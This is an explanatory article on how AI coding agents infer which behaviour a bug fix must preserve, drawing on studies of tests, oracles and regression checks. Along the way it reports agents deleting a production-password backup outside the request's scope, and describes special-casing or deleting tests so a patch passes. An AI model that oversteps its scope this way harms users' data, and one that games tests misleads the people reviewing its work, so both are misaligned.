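# How AI Coding Agents Can Infer What Must Not Change When Asked to Fix Failing Code

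## What a request to fix failing code leaves unsaid

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI or GitHub Copilot, is an AI system that carries out requests on a software project, usually written in ordinary language. It can inspect files, plan changes, edit several components, execute commands and run tests (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026, *Beyond the Prompt*). Many requests are for repairs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, and classed 12.1% of the developers' prompts as debugging.

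A user can ask for a repair in as few words as "make this test pass", without saying what must not change. The user almost certainly wants the rest of the program to keep working and would be annoyed if the agent deleted an unrelated file, but may or may not mind if it edits the test. The agent has to infer all this from the request, the tests, the code, the other code that calls it and the project's history.

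A test is code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result against an expected one. A project's tests form its test suite, which developers typically run after each change. A patch is the set of edits an agent or person makes to a code base. A regression is behaviour that worked before a patch and no longer works after it. Researchers grade repairs with two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the patch, and a correct patch must make them pass. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting the two results separately, because a patch can produce the wanted output on one example and break something elsewhere.

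### The late-fee example

Suppose a lending library's software contains this function, written in Python:

```python
def late_fee(days):
    if days < 0:
        raise ValueError("days cannot be negative")
    if days < 5:
        return 0
    return 10
```

The function takes the number of days a book is overdue and returns a fee. It raises an error if the number is negative. One test checks that `late_fee(5) == 0`, and it fails because 5 is not less than 5, so the function returns 10. No test covers negative days, but a report module elsewhere in the project relies on the error they cause. The module runs `late_fee` on every loan and, when it catches the error, lists the loan as having a bad date. The user asks the agent to fix the failing test.

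In variant A, the library's documentation promises borrowers five free days. The code is wrong and the test is right.

In variant B, a developer deliberately shortened the free period from five days to four in the latest commit (a recorded change to the project). The developer updated the function and the documentation but forgot the test. The code is right, and the test is obsolete because it checks behaviour the program is no longer meant to have.

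The request, the function and the failing test are identical in both variants, so an agent that looked only at these would have to guess which variant it was working on.

Real requests are often this bare. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) classified the contents of 718 opening requests from the SWE-chat sessions and found that 64.2% contained only a problem statement. Of the 427 bug-fix requests, 5.4% described the desired behaviour, compared with 73.5% of the bug-fix tasks in two widely used benchmarks. Supplying the desired behaviour raised the success rate on bug fixes by about 8 percentage points. The study's categories for bug reports are the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the problem, the environment and everything else. No category is specifically for what should stay the same, so the study doesn't count how often users mention it. They probably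 do so rarely, given how few mention even the desired behaviour.

Models are less likely to meet a requirement when the prompt leaves it out. *SWE-Gate* (2026) compares repairs that models made with and without a written description of an engineering constraint on the patch. Among GPT-5.5's repairs that passed the functional tests, 54.6% met the constraint when the prompt omitted it and 70.5% when the prompt included it. Even when the prompt stated the constraint, about three in ten of these working repairs violated it.

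### Preservation constraints

A preservation constraint is a requirement, usually unstated, that some existing behaviour or artefact stay as it is while an agent carries out a request. For behaviour, a short formula captures it. Let *f* be the function before the patch, *f′* the function after it, and *R* the set of inputs that the request concerns. Then

*f′(x) = f(x)* for every input *x* outside *R*.

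The patch must do what the user wants for inputs in *R* and behave as the old program did for all others. If `days` is always a whole number, *R* in variant A contains only the number 5. The new function must return 0 for 5, and it must still raise the error for −3, return 0 for 4 and return 10 for 12. *R* is empty in variant B, so the function should not change and the edit belongs in the test.

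The company behind Kiro, a coding tool, bases its bug-fixing procedure on the same split. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox* uses the example of a binary search tree, a branching structure that keeps items in order. In the example, deleting an item crashes the program only if the item has two children and its right child has no left child. Those deletions make up *R*, and every other deletion must behave exactly as before. The procedure also needs a statement of what "fixed" means inside *R*, because otherwise an agent could wrap the deletion in code that suppresses the error and leaves the item in the tree.

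The user never states *R*, and Kiro lists three problems with leaving such a boundary unstated. The agent may reinterpret the boundary at each step and drift. It may fill the gaps in a vague report with guesses that nobody sees until code review. It also has no systematic way to check that it stayed inside the boundary. Kiro's remedy is to write the boundary down. The template in its *Bugfix Specs* has a heading for unchanged behaviour, with lines of the form "WHEN [condition] THEN the system SHALL CONTINUE TO [existing behavior]". For the late fee, one such line would say that the system shall continue to raise an error when `days` is negative. A person or an agent still has to think of that line. Kiro supports the method with worked examples, not measured failure rates.

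A failing test does not determine *R* either, since it identifies only one point in *R* and many sets contain that point. In variant A, changing the comparison to either `days <= 5` or `days < 6` makes the test pass. The two behave the same for whole days, but for a book that is five and a half days late, `days <= 5` charges 10, as the old code did, and `days < 6` charges nothing. Which change respects the preservation constraint depends on whether the fifth free day ends at 5 or just before 6, which the test does not establish.

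*R* is not always obvious, even when the fault is a crash. In *DeepDiff*, Sarker and Lahiri (2026) study patches for security bugs that cause crashes. By their criterion, a patched program should behave like the original on every input that the original handles without crashing. They call any such input on which the two differ a witness. In one case, from the smart-card library OpenSC, a name that translated to too large a number made the program write outside an array. A faulty patch stopped the crash by rejecting every name that the program could read, including valid ones. The patched program compiled, passed the project's own tests and no longer crashed, but any valid name is a witness against it.

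In another OpenSC bug, the crash occurred only when a certain return value was 0, but the developers' patch also deliberately changed what happens when the value is negative. The old code carried on, and the new code reports an error. Sarker and Lahiri therefore treat a witness as a reason for a developer to look, not as proof of a mistake. One witness is enough to show that behaviour changed, but if their check finds none, behaviour may still have changed on inputs it didn't try.

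The formula also leaves "equal" undefined. Suppose a new version of `late_fee` still raised an error for negative days, but a `TypeError` instead of a `ValueError`. A person reading the screen would hardly notice, though if the report module catches only `ValueError`, it would crash on the first bad date.

An agent may also need to preserve things other than behaviour. It could rename `late_fee` to `calculate_fee`, leave every fee as it was, and still break the report module, which calls the function by its old name. The name and parameters belong to the function's interface, the part that other code depends on. Tests may need preserving because they record decisions that people made earlier. Files may also need preserving. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a directory of five files, one of them a backup holding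 the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the agents deleted the backup. In a larger set of paired tasks, removing the explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

The constraints most at risk are probably those whose reasons lie far from the code being repaired. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved an old system to new technology. The agent kept the rules that the old code expressed as plain validation checks but dropped several that sat in optional parameters or in settings loaded at startup, including one that blocked the deletion of certain codes. The negative-days check in `late_fee` is also a plain validation check, so an agent has a fair chance of keeping it, but the agent cannot tell from the function that anything depends on that check.

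### The frame problem

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described an older form of this difficulty, which became known as the frame problem. A description of an action does not list everything that the action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two rules: an object has the new colour after someone paints it, and the new position after someone moves it. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue. Classical logic yields only that the object is in the garden, because neither rule excludes a change of colour when an object is moved.

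One can add a rule that moving an object preserves its colour, and another that painting it preserves its position. But most actions leave most properties alone, so *M* actions and *N* properties require almost *M* × *N* such rules. A user who tried to write out every preservation constraint on a bug fix would face a similarly long list. Logicians avoid this with a default called the "common sense law of inertia", which assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Making this precise took decades because the default has open-ended exceptions (someone may move the object into a pot of paint), but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is more or less solved.

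Software engineers inherited the problem, and *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) examines it for descriptions of what a procedure does. Formal specifications now often include a frame condition, which lists the memory a function may modify and so implies that the rest stays the same. Without one, the calling code has no guarantee about which parts of the program's state the function leaves unchanged, as *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) explains. *Software Change Contracts* (Yi, Qi and colleagues) proposes a "change contract", which is closer to an ordinary repair request. The programmer needs to describe only the intended difference between two versions, not the behaviour that stays the same.

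This default gives a coding agent a sensible starting point, and it is roughly what a human colleague would assume. It is not enough, because the logicians asked what an action does leave unchanged, and the agent also has to work out what it should leave unchanged. Inertia favours keeping the error for negative days, but it cannot show whether the five-day boundary is a fault or a policy. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) noted the similarity to the frame problem when they argued that a designer who specifies "perform task X" usually means X subject to common-sense constraints.

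### Possible responses to the failing test

Faced with the failing late-fee test, an agent has five broad options.

| Response | Variant A: the code is wrong | Variant B: the test is obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Change `< 5` to `<= 5` | Correct, and the error for negative days survives | Reverses the new four-day policy |
| Rewrite the function | May be correct at 5 but lose the error that the report module needs | Reverses the policy, with the same added risk |
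| Special-case the input 5 | Gives the right fees, by luck | Reverses the policy |
| Edit or delete the test | Hides a real fault | Changing the expected fee to 10 is correct; deleting the test leaves the boundary unchecked |
| Ask the user | Safe, but the documentation had the answer | Safe, but the latest commit had the answer |

Models often rewrite code even when the fault is tiny. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave models a function with a boundary error that a one-line edit repairs. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding unrequested input checks, type conversions and other processing. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair, but those tests could not show whether the extra code changed the function's behaviour on other inputs.

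Special-casing means making code return the answer a particular test expects without implementing the intended behaviour. An example here is the line `if days == 5: return 0`. In variant A, this gives the same fees as `days <= 5`, because 5 is the only input that was wrong. If the documentation had promised seven free days, the line would still pass the test, but borrowers would still pay for days six and seven.

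An agent could ask about unstated limits, but Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. Users interrupted the agents in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against their output in another 45.7%, often with corrections or reports of failure. These users were early adopters who had agreed to public logging, and they complained about many things besides broken limits. Asking also takes the user's time, and in both variants of the late-fee example an agent could find the answer by reading the documentation and the latest commit.

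That works because the documentation in the example is up to date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on projects where AGENTS.md, a file of written guidance for coding agents, contradicted the existing code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the outdated file, and in 17 of those 20 the project's original tests then failed.

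## What makes a test or a document evidence of intended behaviour

The test is out of date in variant B of the late-fee example, and so was the written guidance in the AGENTS.md experiment. An agent therefore can't assume that every test or document is right, and has to work out why a particular one counts as evidence of what the program should do. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

### The oracle problem

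A test oracle is a way of determining whether a program's behaviour on a given input is acceptable. In `late_fee(5) == 0`, the input is 5 and the oracle is the requirement that the result equal 0. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) collected 694 publications on the subject in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They formally define an oracle as a partial function from sequences of test activities to true or false, where a test activity is either a stimulus to the program or an observed response. Because the function is partial, an oracle may accept a sequence, reject it or give no verdict.

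To define a good oracle, Barr and colleagues imagine a perfect one. This is the ground truth *G*, which gives the right verdict on every sequence. Nobody can know *G* except for trivial programs, but it allows two definitions, where *a* is any sequence of test activities:

- *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, so that whatever the oracle accepts really is acceptable.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, so that the oracle accepts everything acceptable.

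An oracle is unsound if it accepts wrong behaviour and incomplete if it rejects correct behaviour. The late-fee test checks only the input 5. In variant A, it accepts a fee of 0 and rejects 10, as *G* does. In variant B, it accepts the wrong fee and rejects the right one, so it is both unsound and incomplete. It doesn't check −3 in either variant, so a patch that no longer raises an error for negative days still passes.

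Barr and colleagues sort oracles into four classes. A specified oracle checks behaviour against a formal specification. A derived oracle uses another artefact, such as documentation or a previous version of the program. An implicit oracle detects faults that are wrong in almost any program, such as crashes. The fourth class is a human, who judges from informal expectations and knowledge of the field when the other three are inadequate. Most of the publications they surveyed concern specified oracles (317) or derived ones (245), although testers in industry seldom have a formal specification.

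*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by a teacher of testing, concludes that every oracle is a heuristic, useful but sometimes wrong. It repeats a list of eight kinds of consistency that testers expect of a program, including consistency with its history, claims made about it, its apparent purpose and what users want. In variant B two of these conflict, because a fee of 10 on day 5 matches the program's documentation but not its history. The list does not rank them, so the agent needs some other reason to prefer one.

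### Seven sources of authority

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model wrote an oracle, acted as one or checked one. It defines an oracle's source of authority as what one would cite to defend its verdict, and distinguishes this from the mechanism that produces the verdict. For example, "a model judged the output" describes a mechanism but doesn't identify the source, because the model may have relied on a written requirement or only on its training.

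The review distinguishes seven sources. Six correspond to kinds of oracle that Barr and colleagues already described. The seventh, the model's own knowledge, is new. The table applies all seven to `late_fee`.

| Source of authority | Verdict on day 5 | Verdict on negative days | Error it could pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification (the library's documentation) | 0 in variant A, 10 in variant B | None, if it covers only the free period | A mistaken or outdated statement |
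| Current implementation (the code and its tests) | 10 from the code, 0 from the test | An error from the code, nothing from the tests | Any fault already in the code or the tests |
| Independent reference (another program for the same policy) | Whatever that program charges | Whatever that program does, perhaps a fee of 0 | Faults in the other program |
| Earlier version | 0 in variant B; in variant A, 10 if the fault is old | An error, if the check is old enough | Old faults and abandoned policies |
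| Implicit signs, such as crashes | None, since 0 and 10 both look normal | Possibly a false alarm, since the deliberate error resembles a crash | Any wrong fee that causes no crash |
| A person's criteria | 0 or 10, if the user knows the policy | Perhaps none, if the user has never heard of the report module | A lapse of memory or a misunderstanding |
| The model's own knowledge | A guess from how libraries usually work | A guess, probably an error | A common convention that this library does not follow |

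An agent that relied only on the documentation would be right about day 5 in both variants, but it would have no reason to keep the error for negative days. The strongest reason to keep that error comes from the current code, which is wrong about day 5 in variant A. So an agent has to choose which source to trust for each piece of behaviour, not once for the whole function.

Specifications were the primary source in 35 of the 83 studies. The current implementation and the model's own knowledge were each the primary source in 17, a person's criteria in 7, an independent reference in 5 and an earlier version in 2. No study relied mainly on implicit signs. In 42 studies, just over half, the oracle used no specification. Mughal and Bilal acknowledge that a few missed studies could reverse this narrow majority, but many of these oracles are clearly not based on a written requirement.

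They define a specification fairly broadly, as any explicit description of intended behaviour that someone can inspect, including a comment in the code. An instruction such as "write assertions for this method" does not qualify, because it tells the model what to do without describing what the program should do. By the same rule, "fix the failing test" is not a specification.

The review ranks some sources as easier to defend than others as evidence of intended behaviour, but this ranking is a conceptual claim, and the review did not measure error rates. The ranking covers kinds of source rather than individual artefacts, so a poor specification can deserve less trust than a well-checked second implementation.

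The model's own knowledge is the hardest evidence to defend because nobody can inspect it. Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic (2026), in *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction*, examined SEER, a trained model that predicts whether a test should pass from a method and a test input. On projects outside its training data, SEER was right 86.7% of the time, but about 91% of the cases were passes, and it caught only 3% of the failures. Their own predictor caught 23%, but most of its failure verdicts were false alarms. Both are specialised research models, so these figures are weak evidence about current coding agents, but they show that a predictor can have high overall accuracy while accepting nearly everything.

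### What an existing test records

Suppose the late-fee test suite also contains `late_fee(12) == 10`. A developer might have written that line after reading the library's fee schedule, or might have run the function, seen 10 and copied it into a test. The line would be the same either way, but it is evidence of what the library intended only if it came from the fee schedule. A developer who copied the output would have recorded any value the function returned.

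Some tools generate tests automatically by running the program on many inputs and saving the results as expected values. These tests are good at detecting later changes, but they cannot reveal a fault that was present when the tool ran.

Mughal and Bilal group existing tests with the current implementation because the systems they reviewed treat tests as a record of what the code does now, so an oracle built on those tests inherits any fault in them. They use this rule to classify studies and do not claim that tests never carry independent requirements. Two of the 17 implementation-derived studies tied their tests to an outside requirement, and for those Mughal and Bilal recorded a specification as a second source.

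The rule fits a failing test badly. Unless the failure comes from the test's surroundings, such as a missing file, a failing test cannot be a copy of what the current code does. Its expected value must have come from another source, such as the lending policy in variant A or the policy the library has since dropped in variant B. It could also have been somebody's mistake. The failure does not show whether the source is still valid.

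Passing tests, which an agent is normally supposed to keep passing, are more ambiguous because they fit both histories equally well. The agent has to look outside the test for a clue, such as a comment that cites a rule, a linked bug report, or a commit in which a tool added two hundred tests at once.

### Generated tests that assert existing bugs

Language models can write tests from a requirement or from the code, and several experiments in 2026 measured what happens when that code is wrong. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 318 faulty methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects that have corrected versions. One of the methods should compare two pieces of text by content, but the faulty version returns false when the same text is stored in two different types of object. A model given this version wrote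 a test requiring the method to return false in that case.

A misguided test is one that passes on the faulty version of the code and fails on the corrected one. Eleven models, some of them run both with and without step-by-step reasoning, wrote tests for both versions. On average, 3.84% of their tests were misguided when they read the faulty code, compared with 0.46% when they read the corrected code. The share of tests that exposed the bug was 2.98% with faulty code and 8.51% with corrected code. Most tests fell into neither group, because a faulty method usually behaves correctly on most inputs. About 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the corrected code.

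More capable models may not solve this problem. The models that wrote the most bug-finding tests from corrected code also tended to write the most misguided tests from faulty code (a correlation of 0.90). A plausible reason is that a model that reads code accurately also reproduces its faults accurately. However, most of the models tested were from 2025, and the experiment has not been repeated on the newest ones.

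Tests generated from faulty code can enforce the fault and remain in the test suite. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of these tests enforced the fault: they passed on the faulty code and would fail once someone corrected it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and a normal test-generation tool would have discarded those because such tools keep only tests that pass on the current code.

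The researchers then carried each fault and its test forward through the project's later changes. Between 83% and 91% of the enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end. Most of the others no longer did because someone had rewritten the faulty code. An agent that corrected one of these faults would see a previously passing test fail, and if it treated every passing test as a requirement, it would put the fault back.

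Between 37% and 57% of the enforcing tests expected the program to raise an error. In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing component, so an ordinary call failed, and the generated test required that failure. In nearly all the cases where the researchers could compare versions, the enforced behaviour had not existed before the change, so checking the earlier version could have raised suspicion. A test requiring `late_fee` to raise an error for −3 days would look like strong support for keeping the negative-days check, but a model that had simply read the function would write the same test, so the report module's reliance on the error is better evidence.

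Coverage, the share of the code that a test suite runs, does little to help identify weak suites, because a test can run a faulty line and still pass. For suites generated from buggy code, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found only a weak correlation between coverage and finding the bug.

Documents can inherit bugs in the same way. To reduce misguided tests, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had a model describe what each method was meant to do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. With a prompt that also asked the model to look for mistakes, the share of misguided tests fell from 3.84% to 1.91%, and the share that exposed the bug rose from 2.98% to 4.98%. But human reviewers who read descriptions by two of the models found the original bug preserved in 15% of one model's and 21% of the other's. Such a description would count as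 a specification under Mughal and Bilal's definition, because anyone can inspect it. An agent that finds one should still check whether the author worked from a requirement or from the code.

### When the code and the tests share an author

The more independently code and tests were written, the more strongly their agreement suggests that both are right. Suppose, with invented figures, that anyone reading the library's policy has a one in ten chance of mistaking five free days for four. If one person writes the code and another writes the test from a separate reading, both are right with probability 0.81 and both make the mistake with probability 0.01. When the code and test agree, they are therefore right in 0.81 / 0.82 of cases, or about 99%. If one person writes both from a single reading, they always agree and are right 90% of the time, so a passing test doesn't make the code any more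 likely to be right.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the same danger for coding agents. An agent that misinterprets a specification can write code and tests that match each other but contradict the specification.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this dependence reduces fault detection. They placed a faulty program in a conversation as if the model had just written it, then asked the model for tests. Those tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests that the same models wrote in a new conversation from the task description alone. In a related comparison, giving a model both the description and the faulty code was barely better than giving it the code alone. The models seem to have relied on the code even when they also had the description. Asking them to reason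 step by step did not remove the effect.

A fresh conversation also helped in Sion and April's own experiment, though for a different reason. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from precise specifications and wrote tests for them. The researchers checked which of 46 planted faults the tests could detect. The builder's tests caught 85.1%, and tests by the same model in a fresh conversation caught 95.4%. The builder had left some correct behaviour untested, but its tests and code shared no misreading, since every program it wrote was correct. On one service, it correctly tied the keys that prevent duplicate payments to the user instead of the login session but wrote no test for this, so a later patch could have undone it without any of the builder's tests failing.

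Switching to another company's model did not help. GPT-5.5, also working in a fresh conversation, caught 85.1% of the planted faults, the same as the builder's own tests. That comparison involves only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at the task. But different models also tend to make mistakes in the same places. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated a classic experiment in which programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification. Among 48 programs written by various agents and models, it counted 429 cases of programs failing together, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes coincide more when the models share a developer, and when they are individually more accurate.

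A favourable review by a second agent is weak evidence too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each judge 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The agents' own tests also barely lowered the chance that a mistake went unnoticed.

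Sources that are not independent can still settle some questions. In variant B, the code and the documentation agree on four free days, but one developer changed both in the same commit, so both could reflect the same misunderstanding of the policy. Their agreement is still good evidence that the change was deliberate, because someone who had mistyped the comparison would be unlikely to rewrite the documentation to match. For an agent deciding whether to restore the old boundary, whether the change was deliberate matters more than whether the developer understood the policy. This evidence depends on a person having written the new documentation, because if a tool had regenerated it from the code, a typing mistake would have produced the same commit.

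## Existing tests as a record of what to preserve

A passing test may only record what the code did when someone wrote the test, but it still helps an agent avoid breaking things. The agent can run the test before and after an edit to see whether the behaviour it checks has changed, which is an automatic check that documents and commit messages don't offer.

### Comparing results before and after a patch

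Regression testing means rerunning a project's tests after a change to find out whether the change broke anything. An agent can do it in five steps:

1. Run the test suite before editing anything.
2. Record which tests pass and which fail.
3. Make the patch.
4. Run the same tests again.
5. Compare the two results for each test.

An agent that doesn't run the tests before editing cannot tell a failure it caused from one that was already there. Suppose the late-fee suite has three tests. The first checks that `late_fee(5) == 0`, and the second checks that `late_fee(12) == 10`. The third checks loan renewals and fails because a file it needs isn't installed. In variant A, the agent changes `< 5` to `<= 5` and reruns the suite. The first test now passes, the second still passes and the third still fails. Without the earlier run, the agent might blame its patch for the renewals failure and start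 editing code unrelated to the request.

| Before the patch | After the patch | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | The patch repaired what this test checks |
| Pass | Pass | The behaviour this test checks has survived |
| Pass | Fail | A regression, unless the test is flaky or the request makes it obsolete |
| Fail | Fail | An old, unrelated failure or an unfinished repair |

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, so the agent should rerun a newly failing test before acting on the failure.

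The regressions that a test suite reveals are the tests that passed before the patch but do not pass after it. Counting failures is not enough, because a patch that repairs two tests and breaks two others leaves the count unchanged. A test that passed before the agent deleted it is also a regression, because it no longer passes. The grader that Cuadron and Gupta built for their benchmark follows this rule by counting a test as passed only if it runs and passes, so an agent gains nothing by skipping, renaming or deleting one.

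Benchmarks for coding agents use the same comparison. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used, consists of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. As Alonso, Yovine and Braberman explain in *TDAD* (2026), each task includes a snapshot of the code and lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, which are based on the developers' patch.

An agent at work has neither the developers' patch nor the lists, so it has to treat every passing test as pass-to-pass until it finds a reason not to, such as a change that supersedes the test. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, which follows real projects through 20 successive changes, the developers' later work eventually superseded 24.5% of the tests for earlier changes. The benchmark's grader stops requiring those tests, but only because it can check them against the developers' finished code.

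### Choosing which tests to rerun

Rerunning the whole suite is the simplest option, but on a large project it can take too long to repeat after every edit. Regression test selection saves time by rerunning only the affected tests, those that depend on the changed code directly or through other code. *More Precise Regression Test Selection via Reasoning about Semantics-Modifying Changes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two goals for selection, safety, which means including every affected test, and precision, which means including no others. Tools that aim for both often take longer than rerunning everything, so most tools in use give up some precision for speed.

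After an edit to `late_fee`, a safe selection would include the function's own tests and any report module tests that run it. It could leave out the test for loan renewals if renewals never use `late_fee`.

To make such a selection, a tool needs a record of what each test depends on. Ekstazi, a tool for Java, collects this record while the tests run. STARTS, another Java tool, works it out from the compiled code without running anything, so it can miss a dependency when a program uses reflection (looking up code by name at run time). Earlier studies that Liu and colleagues cite found that this rarely causes a missed test.

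To make both tools more precise, Liu and colleagues read through 250 revisions of five Java projects, looking for changes that triggered unnecessary reruns, such as adding a method that no existing test uses. They then extended Ekstazi and STARTS to recognise many of these changes. Across 1,150 versions of 23 projects, Ekstazi selected 41.7% fewer tests and STARTS 31.8% fewer, with no loss of safety.

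Some newer tools give up safety instead and use machine learning to pick the tests most likely to fail, on the reasoning that a developer needs only one failing test to start debugging. This approach is less suitable for an agent trying to preserve behaviour, because a skipped test may be the only one that checks a particular constraint.

Even a safe selection can't catch a change in behavior that no existing test checks. If the report module's tests use only loans with valid dates, a safe tool will select them and they will pass, even if the error for negative days has disappeared.

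### Giving agents a map of affected tests

Alonso and colleagues adapted test selection for coding agents. Their tool, TDAD (Test-Driven Agentic Development), reads a Python project and builds a graph of its files, functions, classes and tests. Links in the graph show function calls, file imports, and which tests exercise which code. The tool finds many of the test links from file names, for example by pairing `test_fees.py` with `fees.py`.

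For a given change, the tool scores each test by how closely the graph connects it to the changed code:

score = 0.7 × *w* + 0.3 × *c*

Here *w* is a weight for the kind of connection and *c* is the tool's confidence in it. A test that exercises the changed function directly has *w* = 0.95 and *c* = 1, so it scores 0.965. A test that reaches the function through other functions scores 0.658, and one that only imports the changed file scores 0.485. In the late-fee example, the function's own tests would score 0.965 and a test of the report module would probably score 0.658. Alonso and colleagues chose these numbers by judgement and adjusted them by trial.

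The agent receives the result as a text file that maps source files to test files, along with about 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any that fail.

Alonso and colleagues tried this on 100 SWE-bench Verified issues with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that runs on a home computer. For comparison, they also ran the model without the map, and with instructions to write tests first that did not identify the existing tests at risk.

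| | No map | Test-first instructions only | With the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-to-pass tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Issues resolved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Empty patches | 14% | 25% | 26% |

The share of broken tests fell by 70%, but the agent left more issues without a patch and resolved slightly fewer. The researchers attribute this to the agent holding back when the map showed that many tests were at risk. Empty patches break nothing and are excluded from the comparison, so part of the improvement may come from the agent not attempting risky repairs.

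The map also did little to reduce the number of harmful patches. Without it, 26 of 86 patches broke at least one test, and with it 25 of 74 did. Two issues from the astronomy library Astropy account for 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests, so the 70% figure rests on very few cases. On one issue, the patch made without the map broke all 322 pass-to-pass tests, and the patch made with it broke 12. On the other, the patch made without the map broke all 80 tests, and the agent with the map submitted nothing.

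A second trial used a different small model on 25 issues. The map raised the number of resolved issues from six to eight and reduced the number of empty patches, the opposite of its effect in the first trial. The model broke no tests with or without the map, so the trial added no evidence about regressions. Alonso and colleagues did not test the method on leading models, which can process much more of a project at once and may need the map less.

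The agent given test-first instructions did poorly. It attempted more ambitious changes and touched more files without knowing which tests were at risk. Telling an agent to be careful about tests seems to help less than telling it which tests to run, at least for small models.

### Code that the tests never run

Tests can protect only the code they run. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examines 4,882 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents. Test coverage could be measured for 213 Java and 1,664 Python requests that the projects had accepted. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines that agents had added or changed in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python requests, the existing tests ran none of those lines.

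Part of this gap is unavoidable, because many requests added features, and a project has no tests for a feature it doesn't have. Among Python requests that also changed tests, existing tests ran 36.4% of the changed lines in bug fixes but only 18.3% in new features. For Java, the figures were 74.8% and 39.7%, though from only 46 requests. Even so, an agent that fixes a Python bug and sees every existing test pass has often learned little about the lines it changed.

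Agents could write tests to fill the gap, but about half the requests that changed program code didn't change any tests. When agents did change tests, coverage of the agent's own lines rose in only 35.9% of the Java requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. Many of the new Python tests ran code other than the agent's.

Error handling had some of the weakest coverage. Of the added lines that raise an error, 82.3% in Python and 67.5% in Java were not run by any test, old or new. The negative-days check in `late_fee` is this kind of line.

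### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

A test can also run a line without checking it closely enough. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. Python requires text at that point, so the developers' patch converts the password to text. The original test tried only a password that was already text. Twenty-five patches from coding agents left out the conversion and passed, though they would fail if the password were a number.

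Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages. In the first, a language model wrote extra tests, including some for relevant lines that no test ran. In the second, a model wrote deliberately wrong patches that resembled the developers' patch and still passed the tests, and then wrote new tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches from the benchmark's 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

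Aiming tests at lines that no test ran strengthened only eight tasks beyond those already strengthened by the first batch of generated tests. Using deliberately wrong patches strengthened another 53. Most of the remaining weaknesses were therefore in code that the tests already ran but did not check properly.

Yu and colleagues also examined a sample of 100 rejected patches. They classed 46% as having faulty logic and 29% as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed a related branch or another place that used the code. The rest confused types of data, as in the Django example, or mishandled boundary values and empty inputs.

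The 19.78% is not a regression rate, because the new tests check both whether a patch does what the issue asked and whether it leaves other behaviour alone. Models wrote the tests, and some of the tests may reject a patch that the project's developers would accept. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by loosening any test that rejected a patch equivalent to the developers' own, but they relied on a vote by three models to decide which patches were equivalent.

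The problem predates coding agents. Yu and colleagues trace it to two 2015 studies, by Qi and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, of tools that repaired programs automatically and used a test suite to judge the result. Researchers in that field call a patch plausible if it passes all the tests and correct only if it fixes the bug. If the test suite is weak, a tool can produce a patch that works for the tested cases but few others. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that matches its data too closely to predict new data well.

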